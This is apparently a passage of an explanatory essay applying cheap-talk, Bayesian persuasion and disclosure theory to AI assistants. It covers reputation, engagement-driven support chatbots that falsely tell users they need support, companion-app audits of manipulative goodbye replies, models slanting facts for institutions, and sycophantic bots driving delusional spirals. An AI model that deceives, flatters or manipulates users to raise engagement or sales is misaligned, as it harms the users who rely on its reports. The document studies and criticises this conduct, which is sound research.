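It is much weaker evidence about an assistant whose developers have trained it on sales. That assistant would send many messages, find out which ones led to purchases and adjust. If users began to discount its numbers, it could learn to inflate them more. In the benchmark, each model sent one message per state and got no feedback, so it could not learn how a receiver would react.

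### Senders that learn from rewards

Experiments with much simpler programs provide that feedback. Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, had two programs learn Crawford and Sobel's game from scratch, one as sender and one as receiver. The game had 21 states and 21 messages, none of which meant anything at the start. For each state, the sender keeps an estimate of the payoff from each message. It picks messages by the Boltzmann rule, so it usually sends the one with the highest estimate but sometimes tries others, and it experiments less as time goes on. After each round it updates the estimate for the message it sent:

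new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (payoff received − old estimate)

The receiver learns which action to take after each message in the same way. Condorelli and Furlan ran this 1,000 times at each level of bias, for up to ten million rounds.

The two programs came close to the most informative equilibrium, and they communicated less as the bias grew. At intermediate biases they exchanged somewhat more information than the equilibrium predicts, but the excess shrank when the programs had more time to experiment. Ten senders and ten receivers paired at random also developed a common code, but needed ten times as many rounds. In one variant, where low states were more likely than high ones, the receiver did worse at some biases than if it had ignored every message. Condorelli and Furlan have no explanation for this.

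The result changes if only the sender has to learn. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) pair a similar learning sender with a receiver who always knows the sender's current code and responds to it perfectly. They prove that if the bias is larger than half the distance between neighbouring states, the sender never settles on any of Crawford and Sobel's equilibria, so its code keeps changing.

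In their simulations, with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the sender used the same message for the highest states. In each lower state, it learned to use a message that belonged to a higher state. The messages for the lowest states therefore fell out of use, and the receiver learned to treat them as uninformative and answer with the average action. That response suited the sender in the middle states, so the sender began using those messages there, and the cycle continued. Both parties did better than in the most informative equilibrium, because at any given moment most messages still indicated a narrow range of states.

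These gains depend on a receiver who keeps up with every change. Calvano and colleagues expect that a slower receiver would learn less, and that communication might collapse into babbling. A chatbot's users are more like the slower receiver, since they rarely know when a company has retrained its model or how that changed its advice.

Learning can cause exaggeration even when the sender has no bias. While the sender is still experimenting, a sensible receiver treats an extreme report with caution because it may have been a random trial. An aligned sender then learns to overstate because doing so gets better results. In the simulations without a bias, the pair still achieved at least 98 per cent of the possible gain with the final codes, but no code revealed every state.

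### People in the laboratory

People who play the game in experiments resemble the language models more than the learning programs. In *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, Cai and Wang (2006) found that senders revealed less when their preferences differed more from the receivers', as the theory predicts. But their messages were more informative than in the most informative equilibrium, and receivers relied on them more than they should have. Average payoffs were still very close to the prediction.

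Many later experiments have repeated this result. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* summarises 25 years of them and finds little or no evidence of intervals. Senders instead tend to report the hidden state plus some amount, much as the language models did.

One explanation is that people reason only a few steps ahead. In economists' level-k model, the simplest sender tells the truth and the simplest receiver believes it. A level-1 sender expects to be believed and adds b to the true state. A level-1 receiver expects this and subtracts b, so a level-2 sender adds 2b, and so on. Reports can't be higher than 1, so a sender that adds more has to report 1 in more of the high states. With b = 0.12, a level-1 sender reports 1 whenever the state is above 0.88, and a level-2 sender whenever it is above 0.76. The language models' messages look like those of a level-1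 sender.

Wang, Spezio and Camerer tested this explanation in *Pinocchio's Pupil* by tracking senders' eyes. What senders looked at on the screen fitted level-k reasoning. Their messages and gaze together predicted the true state about twice as often as the equilibrium would, and receivers with that information could have earned 16 to 21 per cent more.

People may also tell the truth because they dislike lying. Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. strategic thinking*, designed an experiment to separate this motive from strategic thinking. They found that the vast majority of truthful messages in the strategic game were also the sender's best response to what they believed the receiver would do. Much of the honesty in these experiments may therefore depend on senders' expectations, and could disappear if those changed. The benchmark can't separate these explanations for language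 models, whose developers also train them to be truthful.

### What a longer conversation can add

So far the assistant has sent one message. Robert Aumann and Sergiu Hart proved in 2003 that a long conversation can achieve more than a single message, even if only one party has private information. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan showed in 2004 how this works in Crawford and Sobel's game.

With a bias of 0.1 and one message, the best equilibrium has a boundary at 0.3, and the user loses 0.0308 on average. In a longer conversation, the assistant first says whether the right share is below or above 0.2. If it is below, the user chooses 0.1. If it is above, the assistant and the user draw lots. With probability 5/9 the conversation continues and the assistant says whether the share is below or above 0.4. The user then chooses 0.3 if it is below and 0.7 if it is above. Otherwise the conversation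 stops and the user chooses 0.6.

When the assistant knows that the right share is exactly 0.2, it does best if the user chooses 0.3. If it says "below", she chooses 0.1 and it loses 0.2² = 0.04. If it says "above", it loses nothing with probability 5/9 and 0.3² = 0.09 otherwise, an average of 0.04. It is therefore indifferent between the two answers, and in every other state it strictly prefers the truthful first answer. The risk that the conversation will stop at a bad moment deters it from exaggerating. The user's loss falls to 0.0300, and the assistant's falls by the same amount.

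Neither party can be allowed to control the lottery, because the user would always choose to continue and an assistant that wanted 0.6 would choose to stop. If they meet face to face, each can name a number from 0 to 8 at the same time, and they continue if the sum leaves a remainder below 5 when divided by 9. In a chat window they take turns, so whoever wrote second could pick the outcome. They would need a source of randomness outside the conversation.

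The gain is also small. Maria Goltsman and others proved in 2009 that no exchange of cheap talk can bring the user's loss below b(1 − b)/3, even with a neutral mediator to pass messages. At a bias of 0.1 this limit is 0.0300, which the lottery reaches. At 0.12 it is 0.0352, which matches the single-message loss to four decimal places. Conversation can help more when the bias is larger. At b = 1/4, a single message is useless and the user loses 0.0833, while the limit is 0.0625.

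In these results the user has no private information, so her messages serve only to make the lottery fair. A user who also has to explain what she wants has other reasons to keep talking.

### Reputation

An assistant may stay honest to keep the trust of a user who will consult it again. Joel Sobel studied this in 1985 with a sender who is either a friend or an enemy. A simple version uses the choice between Bronze and Gold. Bronze is cheaper with probability 0.6, and the user thinks her assistant is equally likely to be aligned or commissioned. She now makes two purchases and finds out after the first which plan was cheaper. In the second purchase, both her savings and the commission are V times as large.

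Suppose Bronze is cheaper the first time. If a commissioned assistant says "Gold", it earns 1, but she finds out that it lied and ignores it the second time. If it says "Bronze", it earns nothing at first but keeps her trust, so it can say "Gold" the second time, whichever is cheaper, and earn V. So when V is above 1, the assistant tells the truth about the small purchase and saves any lie for the large one.

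The user benefits, since she makes the right first purchase every time instead of 70 per cent of the time. But she can't learn from the first answer which kind of assistant she has, because both kinds behave the same way. A record of honest answers about small matters is weak evidence about what an assistant will say when more money is at stake.

Concern for reputation can also make an aligned assistant lie, as Stephen Morris showed in 2001. Suppose the user in the example never finds out which plan was cheaper, and a commissioned assistant cares only about today's sale, so it always says "Gold". If aligned assistants are honest, hearing "Gold" lowers the probability that the user's assistant is aligned from 0.5 to (0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5), or about 0.29. At that probability she won't follow its advice on the second purchase and will buy Bronze whatever it says. Hearing "Bronze" convinces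 her that the assistant is aligned.

Suppose Gold is cheaper and the assistant is aligned. If it says "Gold", the user buys the right plan now, which is worth 1, and later buys Bronze without listening, which is worth 0.6V on average. If it says "Bronze", she buys the wrong plan now but follows its advice later, which is worth V. The assistant and the user have the same payoff, so the lie is better for both of them when V is above 2.5. The assistant then recommends the wrong plan so that she will believe it later, when the choice matters more.

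A user who understood this would no longer learn anything about the plans from the first answer, because an aligned assistant would say "Bronze" in either case. She would still learn which kind of assistant she had, but only while commissioned assistants kept saying "Gold". A commissioned assistant whose objective also included the second sale would say "Bronze" too.

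## A support chatbot that earns by keeping users engaged

The biased advisers discussed so far chose each message after seeing the facts. An adviser that can commit to a reporting rule in advance is easier to believe. *Sweet Little Lies* (Pahuja, Guo and Syed, 2026) applies this idea to emotional-support chatbots such as Replika. In its model, a user is unsure whether she needs support. The chatbot has this information and tells her either that she does or that she doesn't. She then keeps talking or leaves. The developer earns 1 if she stays and 0 if she leaves, whether or not she needs support. During training, the developer decides how often the chatbot will give each report when she needs support and when she doesn't, and the user knows these frequencies.

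Staying is worth 1 − x to the user if she needs support, leaving is worth x if she doesn't, and the wrong choice is worth 0. She therefore stays if she thinks the probability that she needs support is at least x. Let p be that probability before she hears anything. If p is already above x, she stays without any persuasion. If it is below x, the developer does best if the chatbot reports every real need and also reports a need in some of the other cases:

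false-report rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − x) ÷ x

Suppose p is 0.3 and x is 0.5, which makes the rate 3/7. Out of 100 users, 30 need support, and the chatbot tells them so. It also tells 30 of the other 70 that they need support. A user who gets this report therefore has a 50% chance of needing support, which is just enough to make her stay. The chatbot keeps 60 users, compared with 30 if it were honest and none if it said nothing.

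If the threshold is 0.75, the rate falls to 1/7, so the chatbot misleads only 10 of the 70 and keeps 40 users in total. Users who are harder to convince therefore get more honest reports.

Commitment would also have helped the commissioned assistant that couldn't convince anyone to buy Gold. If it could commit to saying "Gold" whenever Gold was cheaper and in two thirds of the other cases, the user would believe it and buy Gold 80 per cent of the time. She would still get the right plan only 60 per cent of the time, the same as without advice.

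### Beliefs that average to the prior

The support example uses the same numbers as Kamenica and Gentzkow's story of the prosecutor and the judge. The prosecutor designs an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. An incriminated defendant is then as likely to be guilty as innocent, which is just enough for the judge to convict.

Bayes' rule requires users' average belief to equal the prior under any such design, because a user who expected the reports to raise her belief on average should have raised it already. Here, 60 per cent of users end with a belief of 0.5 and 40 per cent with a belief of 0, so the average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which is the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only limit, so a sender that can commit can produce any spread of beliefs that averages to the prior.

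They find the best spread with a method called concavification. It starts with a graph of the developer's payoff against the user's belief. The payoff is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 up. A string stretched tightly over the top of this graph would rise in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.5, then stay flat. The string's height at the prior of 0.3 is the most the developer can earn, which is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. The best rule produces the beliefs at the two ends of the sloping part, 0 and 0.5.

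The graph also shows why honest reports earn the developer less. They leave users with beliefs of 0 or 1, but a user who is certain that she needs support earns the developer no more than one who is only just convinced. The developer therefore earns more by convincing more users, even though each is less certain.

A different source of income could change this. Suppose the developer earned money for each minute a user spent with the chatbot, and that time were proportional to the square of her belief. Honest reports would then earn 0.3 on average and silence 0.09, so honesty would be the best rule. If the time were proportional to the square root of her belief, silence would earn 0.55 and honesty 0.3, and the developer would want the chatbot to reveal nothing. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the first result holds for all convex payoffs, such as the square, and the second for all concave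 payoffs, such as the square root.

### What the user loses

Pahuja and colleagues conclude that deception can increase engagement without reducing the user's payoff. Whether that is right depends on the comparison:

| Reporting rule | Users who stay | User's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No reports | 0% | 0.35 |
| The developer's best rule | 60% | 0.35 |
| Honest reports | 30% | 0.50 |

The user is no worse off than if the chatbot had said nothing, but she is worse off than with an honest chatbot. The chatbot's information could have been worth 0.15 to her, and under the developer's rule she gets none of that value. A user who heard an honest report that she needed support would stay. Pahuja and colleagues miss the loss because they assume that users would never engage with a chatbot that always told the truth.

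The average also combines gains for some users with losses for others. Compared with no reports, the 30 users who need support each gain 0.5 because they stay, and the 30 whom the chatbot misleads each lose 0.5. A naive user would do worse, because the chatbot could tell her every time that she needed support, and her average payoff would fall to 0.15.

Most people have some idea of how they are doing. Pahuja and colleagues therefore give the user a private feeling that the chatbot can't observe and that matches the user's true state with probability α. To convince even users who feel fine, the chatbot has to multiply its false-report rate by (1 − α)/α. If α is 0.8, the rate falls from 3/7 to 3/28. Pahuja and colleagues conclude that self-awareness is a natural defence against manipulation.

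They are right that it reduces engagement, but their rule is not the developer's best one. That rule keeps 37.5 per cent of users, while a silent chatbot would keep 38 per cent, because users who feel bad would stay anyway. The developer can keep 43 per cent with a chatbot that never clearly tells a user she is fine. This chatbot reports a need in 4/9 of the cases where there is one and in 1/21 of the others, and is otherwise noncommittal. Users who feel bad stay whatever they hear, and users who feel fine stay if they hear that they need support. The user's average payoff is 0.40, the same as she would get by trusting her feelings and ignoring the chatbot.

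### How much useful information gets through

Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, study a user who has many things to find out, not just one as in these examples. The state is a string of n bits, and each bit could represent, for example, whether she needs help with a particular part of her life. She guesses every bit and scores a point for each correct guess. The assistant sees the whole string, commits to a reporting rule and scores a point each time she guesses 1, correctly or not.

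Let R₀ be the score she expects without any reports. Yachbes and Tardos prove that if the assistant uses a rule that is best for itself, her expected score is at most (n + R₀) ÷ 2. The reports can therefore close at most half the gap between R₀ and a perfect score of n. She can always guess the more likely value of each bit, so R₀ is at least n/2, and the reports can raise her expected score by at most 50%.

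The proof starts from how points are scored. A correct guess of 1 gives both the user and the assistant a point, while a correct 0 or a wrong 1 gives a point to only one of them. Their combined score therefore can't exceed n plus the expected number of bits that are 1, so a higher score for the assistant lowers the most the user can get.

The assistant can also guarantee itself a good score by drawing a decoy string from the prior and showing it to the user beside the real one, without telling her which is which. Wherever either string has a 1, she considers 1 at least as likely as 0. If she guesses 1 when the two are equally likely, the assistant gets a point at every such position. Its best rule must do at least as well, which limits her score.

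If the bits are independent, some of the assistant's messages carry information, but she scores no better than she would without them. The assistant can treat each bit like the single question in the support example. When a bit is probably 0, it reports every real 1 and adds as many false ones as it can while she still believes the reports. She loses as much from the false reports as she gains from the true ones. When a bit is probably 1, the assistant can leave her to guess 1.

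When the bits are related, a message about one also reveals information about the others, so the assistant can't steer every guess as far as it could if the bits were independent. Yachbes and Tardos give an example with six bits, in which only six of the 64 possible strings ever occur. Without reports, the user expects 3.1 correct guesses. If the bits were independent and had the same individual probabilities, the assistant could get her to guess 1 an average of 5.8 times, but in this example it can average only 5. The user gains the 0.8 that the assistant loses, which raises her expected score to 3.9, or 39/31 (about 1.26) times what she would get without reports.

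The highest possible ratio is not yet known, but it lies between 39/31 and 3/2. For both bounds, Yachbes and Tardos assume that when several rules are equally good for the assistant, it uses the one that is best for the user. Their result sets an upper limit on how much a single misaligned assistant can help, and competition between several assistants could raise that limit.

### Whether a chatbot can commit

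All of these results assume that the user knows the reporting rule and that the assistant can't depart from it. Researchers disagree about whether this describes a language model. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026), the study that tested eight models as biased advisers, argues that cheap talk is the right model. Its reason is that a language model gives its advice after seeing the relevant facts and can't commit to a rule that an outsider has verified.

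*The Compliance Gap* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that developers who train a model on people's ratings of its answers in effect choose a reporting rule that moves users' beliefs in a profitable direction. Pahuja and colleagues also treat training as the moment of commitment. *Efficient Model-agnostic Alignment via Bayesian Persuasion* (2024) goes further, treating a small model's network as the signalling strategy in a system where the small model advises a large one. The small model announces this strategy to the large one before seeing any information.

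Part of the disagreement is about whether the sender is the chatbot, which speaks after seeing the facts, or its developer, who decided earlier how it would respond to them. *Information Bargaining* (2025) splits commitment into three parts: the sender has to choose its rule before it learns the state, tell the receiver honestly what the rule is, and then follow it. A chatbot with fixed weights largely meets the timing condition, and it follows its rule until the company retrains it or edits its system prompt. But users can't read the rule, because nobody can tell from billions of weights how often a chatbot will report a need that isn't there.

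That gap matters because the developer could exploit it. At a false-report rate of 3/7, users believe the chatbot just enough to stay. If they couldn't detect a change, the developer could raise the rate to 1 and keep all 100 users instead of 60. Users who realised this would stop believing the reports and leave. A chatbot with a fixed rule that users can't observe is therefore no more credible than one using cheap talk. Hasani Balyani and colleagues seem to be right about a new user's first conversation.

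Even then, the persuasion model sets an upper limit. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender can't gain more in any other communication game than it can with full commitment. In the support example, no chatbot can keep more than 60 per cent of users who reason by Bayes' rule and know its incentives, but this limit doesn't apply to naive users.

### Learning the rule from experience

Users can also learn a chatbot's rule from its record. In *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (2024), a receiver who doesn't know the sender's rule chooses her responses using only past interactions. Cheap talk and persuasion with commitment then become the same game, because the sender's promises don't affect her responses. How honest the sender has to be depends on how the receiver learns.

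*Frequentist Persuasion* (2025) studies receivers who estimate what messages mean from a limited sample. Suppose a user knows whether each of 20 past reports of a need was true, and will believe the next one if at least half were. With a false-report rate of 3/7, each report is true half the time, so she believes the next one with a probability of only 0.59, and the chatbot keeps about 35 per cent of users instead of 60. With a rate of 1/7, three quarters of the reports are true, so she almost always believes the next one. The chatbot then keeps 40 per cent of users, and the developer now earns more from the more honest rule.

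Probine, Karabag and Topcu (2025), in *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion*, find a similar effect more generally. They derive an upper limit on what a sender loses when the receiver has to infer the sender's rule from repeated interactions. The limit is lower when the rule uses fewer messages and when the messages make the receiver's best action clearer. When they optimised a system of safety alerts for people who had to learn what the alerts meant, it used fewer kinds of alert and left people in less doubt about what to do.

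This discipline works only if users find out which reports were true. Someone who bought the wrong health plan will find out from the bills, but someone who talked to a chatbot for an hour and felt a little better may never know whether she needed to.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment*, propose to supply the missing record. In their model, the rule binds the sender only with probability ρ. Otherwise the sender can report anything, and the user can't tell whether the rule applied. In the support example, an unbound chatbot would always report a need, so if ρ is 0.8, unbound reports alone produce a false-report rate of 0.2. The developer can set the binding rule's false-report rate at 2/7, which brings the overall rate to 3/7. The chatbot still keeps 60 per cent of users, so the developer does as well as under full commitment.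 But if ρ is below 4/7, unbound reports alone push the rate above 3/7, and users stop believing any report of a need.

The user in Zhang and Li's model doesn't know which of several possible senders she faces, so a trusted certifier publishes a sample of the sender's reports together with what turned out to be true. If the sample shows that following the advice is in her interest, she can rely on it. Otherwise, the system closes the channel. Zhang and Li prove that after a sample passes, following the advice is part of an equilibrium. This works only if the certifier can establish the truth, the developer has no influence on the sample, and the sender behaves the same way afterwards, so a company that retrained its chatbot would need a new certificate.

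### Persuaders that describe their own rule

An assistant could also tell the user its rule. In *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), language models play sender and receiver in natural language, but the sender still commits to its rule publicly, as in the standard model. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) drops that requirement and has the persuader describe its rule during the conversation. A car seller might tell a buyer to assume that when a car is bad, he lies about it 80 per cent of the time. If half of all cars are good, a buyer who believes this and hears that a car is good should raise her estimate from 0.5 to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.56. The persuader chooses the percentages to make acceptance as likely as possible.

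He et al. tested eight language models as persuaders in 100 scenarios, five of which also acted as listeners. One version of the method spelled out the calculation and another used everyday language. When the persuader knew the relevant probabilities and payoffs, DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded 98 per cent of the time with the calculation version and 83 per cent with the everyday-language version, compared with 58 per cent for simple persuasion and 56 per cent for emotional appeals and other rhetoric. When both sides had to work out the probabilities and payoffs from the story, the everyday-language version did best, at 96 per cent, but simple persuasion reached 84 per cent. Smaller models tended to accept whatever they heard, and this sycophancy inflates some of the results.

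The researchers also checked whether the listeners were following the reasoning. With listeners that knew the theory, correct calculations succeeded 80 per cent of the time and incorrect ones 56 per cent. But calculations irrelevant to the decision succeeded 75 per cent of the time, so much of the effect seems to come from simply including a calculation. Human judges reacted similarly. In blind comparisons, 25 AI researchers preferred the messages built on the theory 63 per cent of the time, and some said the calculations gave "a sense of authority" even when they hadn't fully checked them.

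He and colleagues present the method as Bayesian persuasion without prior commitment, but the seller's description of his own honesty is cheap talk. A seller who lied about every bad car could give the same description, and a buyer who suspected this would learn nothing from hearing that a car was good. Her estimate would stay at 0.5. The experiments show that language models, and perhaps people, often accept a reporting rule because the party that benefits from it says it is following the rule. Such listeners are closer to the naive user than to Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge.

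### Companion apps when users say goodbye

Real companion apps also try to keep users talking, though in a different way from the chatbot in the model. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026) reports an audit of how six leading apps respond when a user says goodbye after a short conversation, based on 200 replies from each app. Across five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of the replies were emotionally manipulative, ranging from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. In these replies, the chatbots complained that the user was leaving too soon, hinted that she would miss something, claimed to need her, or described holding her back. The sixth app, a mental wellness app called Flourish, produced none.

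The researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and then say goodbye, varying only how the companion replied to the goodbye. After a neutral reply, people stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages on average. When the companion wrote that it wanted to say one more thing before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. When it begged them not to go, they sent 0.93 messages. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, hinting at something more worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

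De Freitas attributes the extra engagement to curiosity and anger, and finds no sign that people stayed because they were enjoying themselves. In 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, about three quarters of the people repeated that they wanted to leave. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that users stay because they have concluded that staying is probably good for them. The participants were paid and new to the companion, so the effect on people who have used one for months could be larger or smaller.

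One finding does fit the theory. People who saw a reply as manipulative were less likely to keep talking out of curiosity, much as users with a higher threshold are harder to mislead in the model. This defence is weakest against the most effective tactic, the hint of something more. When a further 1,137 people each read one of the replies and rated the company behind it, begging and threats of restraint made them more inclined to quit the app and to warn others about it, but the hint had no measurable effect on either. De Freitas said in an interview (Karpas, 2026, *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*) that people are not very good at detecting this kind of manipulation, and that an app with an incentive to use it will do so unless users become aware of it.

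Lawmakers in nearly every American state have introduced chatbot safety bills, but Karpas found that most concentrate on disclosure, such as regular reminders that the user is talking to a chatbot. The user in the persuasion model already knows this, and knowing it doesn't help her. She would be better protected if she knew how often the chatbot's claims that she needs support, or its promises of one more thing, turn out to be true.

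## A chatbot that flatters with true statements

A chatbot can mislead a user without saying anything false by choosing which true things to tell her. But in disclosure games, where the sender can't lie, the best-known result is that withholding evidence sometimes fails completely.

Suppose an assistant sells a health plan that is equally likely to be worth $100, $200, $300, $400 or $500 to the user. It knows the value and can either prove it or stay silent. The user pays whatever she expects the plan to be worth. If the assistant never proved anything, she would pay $300, so an assistant with a $400 or $500 plan would gain by proving its value. Once she expects this, she infers from silence that the plan is worth $300 or less, and she pays only $200, the average of the three remaining values. An assistant with a $300 plan then gains by proving its value. Once she expects that too, she pays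 only $150 when the assistant is silent, so an assistant with a $200 plan also proves its value, and a user who sees no proof can conclude that the plan is worth $100. Economists call this unraveling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each proved a version of it in 1981.

The user in this example pays more whenever her estimate rises, so every assistant has a reason to distinguish itself from those with worse plans. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* points out that unraveling can fail if her only choice is whether to buy. At a fixed price of $250, she would buy a plan of unknown value because she expects it to be worth $300. No assistant then gains by proving anything, and she overpays two times in five.

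### Why silence often goes unpunished

Unraveling also depends on the user knowing that the assistant has evidence. Suppose it has proof of a plan's value only half the time, and she can't tell when. An assistant with proof that a plan is worth only $100 or $200 can then stay silent, and she can't distinguish it from one that has no proof. In equilibrium she pays about $257 after silence, and the assistant offers proof only for plans worth $300 or more. Chatbot users are often in this position, because they can't tell whether the chatbot found nothing against a plan or left out something it found.

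Proving a plan's value can also take work, such as assembling documents. If that work costs the assistant $60 in the example, there are two equilibria. In one, the assistant still proves the value of any plan worth $200 or more. In the other, it stays silent about the $200 plan too. The user then pays $150 after silence, while proving the plan's value would leave the assistant with only $140 after the $60 cost.

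So a cost makes withholding possible but doesn't guarantee it. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, prove this more generally and correct a common claim to the contrary. They treat missing evidence as an infinite cost, so one model covers both missing evidence and costly disclosure. They fitted the model to companies' earnings forecasts and estimated that disclosure costs were high on average and varied widely. Many of the forecasts contained bad news, which older models with a single fixed cost would rule out.

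Finally, users may not treat silence as bad news. In laboratory experiments reported by Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin in 2021, senders tended to withhold unfavourable information, and receivers were not sceptical enough when senders disclosed nothing. If the user in the example always took silence to mean an average plan, she would pay $300 for plans worth $100 or $200. Software can make a similar mistake. In an illustration by Mahmud and colleagues, an insurer's software agent detects that a claim leaves out a patient's risk factors, but draws the wrong conclusion and assesses the claim too favourably.

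### Room for only some of the facts

A sender that discloses some facts still has to leave others out. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, describes a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one model has a lower lifetime cost. The chart may be accurate, but the buyer doesn't see the charts the salesman chose not to show.

Suppose a health plan has two features, each equally likely to be good or bad, and the assistant can mention only one. It mentions a good one if there is one. Three quarters of plans have at least one good feature, but only a third of those have two. A user who hears about a good feature should think the other is good with probability 1/3, while a naive user, who ignores how the assistant chose what to mention, would think 1/2. With ten features, hearing about a good one should raise the expected number of good features only from 5 to 5.005, because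 nearly every plan has at least one. A naive user would expect 5.5.

To make this correction, the user has to know how many facts the assistant could choose from. A user who hears about one good feature can't tell whether it was the best of two or the best of ten. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) recounts that economists have studied senders with an unknown number of facts since the 1990s.

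Selection can also help the user if the assistant knows what she cares about. Suppose she only wants to know whether a plan covers her surgeon. The assistant will tell her if the plan does, so if it talks about dental care instead, she can infer that her surgeon isn't covered. Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2019), in *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure*, show that both sides can benefit when senders learn about receivers before choosing what to disclose. This depends partly on whether the receivers are wary, because a user who didn't expect the assistant to tailor its answer would learn about dental care but nothing about her surgeon.

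Language models slant true information even when they have room for all of it. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 model configurations three favourable and three unfavourable facts about a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product. The models summarised the facts once neutrally and once for an institution that wanted, for example, more people to sign up. When given the institution's goal, the models left out few additional unfavourable facts, at most the equivalent of one extra in about every eleven summaries. But they put favourable facts first more often, by 4 to 17 percentage points depending on the model, and all of them worded the facts more favourably, so that a maximum cost of $8,900 might become "just $8,900".

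Disclosure theory doesn't account for this kind of slant, because a rational reader who sees all six facts reaches the same conclusion in any order. The scores describe only the summaries, not readers' beliefs afterwards, but psychologists have long known that order and wording can change people's judgements.

### A flattering bot and two facts a day

A chatbot can also select facts to agree with the user rather than to sell her something. Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they already believe or want to hear, and training on users' ratings encourages it. It may contribute to what the press calls "AI psychosis", in which people become convinced of outlandish beliefs after long conversations with a chatbot. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes an accountant, Eugene Torres, who came to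 believe within weeks that he was trapped in a false universe. The Human Line Project, a support organisation, has documented almost 300 such cases.

Chandra and colleagues model a user who wonders whether vaccines are safe, which in the model they are. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. She states an opinion, "safe" or "dangerous", choosing each with the probability she currently gives it.
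2. The bot privately draws two facts, such as the day's headlines. Each fact points to safety with probability 3/5 and to danger with probability 2/5. If vaccines were dangerous, these probabilities would be reversed.
3. The bot reports one fact. With probability π it flatters her by choosing the report that best supports what she just said. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
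4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

The user starts at even odds and the conversation lasts 100 rounds. Chandra and colleagues ran it 10,000 times for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They say a catastrophic delusional spiral has occurred if the user becomes at least 99 per cent sure, at any point, that vaccines are dangerous, and they counted how often this happened.

They compared two bots and two users. The fabricating bot invents a supporting fact if it has none, while the factual bot can only choose between two true facts. The naive user thinks the bot always picks at random. The informed user knows that the bot may flatter her and how, but not how often. She starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, and learns about π and vaccines together.

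| | Naive user | Informed user |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricating bot | More spirals than with an impartial bot at every π from 0.1, reaching 50% at π = 1 | Far fewer, but still more than with an impartial bot for π from 0.1 to 0.5. The rate declines from 0.6 |
| Factual bot | Fewer than with the fabricating bot, but more than with an impartial bot from π = 0.1 | Fewer than for naive users, but more than with an impartial bot from π = 0.2, and more than with the fabricating bot |

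Chandra and colleagues also tested a bot that made up facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion. Naive users had fewer spirals with this bot than with the one that made up facts to agree with them, at every positive π, so agreeing with users does harm beyond that caused by false information alone.

In the model, selected truths can produce a spiral. A naive user multiplies her odds of danger by 1.5 after a report of danger and by 2/3 after a report of safety, so she passes 99 per cent once she has heard 12 more reports of danger than of safety. If she says "dangerous" to a factual bot that always flatters, it can agree unless both facts point to safety, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. It therefore agrees 64 per cent of the time, whereas an impartial bot would report danger 40 per cent of the time. If she says "safe", the flattering bot agrees 84 per cent of the time.

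When she gives danger even odds, these two tendencies balance and 40 per cent of the reports point to danger, the same as with an impartial bot. The more she believes in danger, the more often she says so. Once her belief passes about 71 per cent, more than half of the reports support it, and her belief tends to keep rising. With these numbers, about 15 per cent of naive users reach 99 per cent confidence in the falsehood, even though everything the bot says is true.

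### Why facts mislead informed users more often

Chandra and colleagues suspect that the factual bot harms informed users more than the fabricating bot does because its flattery is harder to detect. The probabilities support this. When a user thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false, an impartial bot agrees with her half the time, a factual bot that always flatters agrees 74 per cent of the time, and a fabricating bot agrees every time. After a few rounds, she would have strong reason to suspect the fabricating bot.

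A second reason is that the factual bot still gives her information. Suppose she knows that her bot always flatters. If it fabricates, its reports depend only on what she said, so she ignores them, stays at even odds and never reaches 99 per cent confidence in anything. If it is factual and agrees that vaccines are dangerous, she knows that at least one of the two facts pointed that way. This has a probability of 0.84 if vaccines are dangerous and 0.64 if they are safe, so she multiplies her odds of danger by 0.84 ÷ 0.64, or about 1.31. If it disagrees, both facts must have pointed to safety, so she multiplies her odds of danger by 0.16 ÷ 0.36, or about 0.44.

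Her belief therefore keeps moving, usually towards the truth but occasionally far away from it. The factual bot misleads more of the informed users than the fabricating bot does, partly because it also teaches more of them that vaccines are safe. A bot that told informed users nothing would rank best if we counted only spirals.

### How often an ideal reasoner can go wrong

There is a strict limit on how often flattery can mislead informed users, although the study's title suggests that even ideal reasoners are vulnerable to it. For example, a user might have 20,000 conversations, each about a different vaccine, with half the vaccines dangerous and half safe. Each conversation stops if she becomes 99 per cent sure that the vaccine is dangerous. If her model of the bot is right on average, she will be right in at least 99 out of 100 of the stopped conversations. Only 10,000 of the vaccines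 are dangerous, so she can be wrong about at most 10,000 ÷ 99, or about 101, of the safe ones, which is 1/99 of them (about 1.01 per cent).

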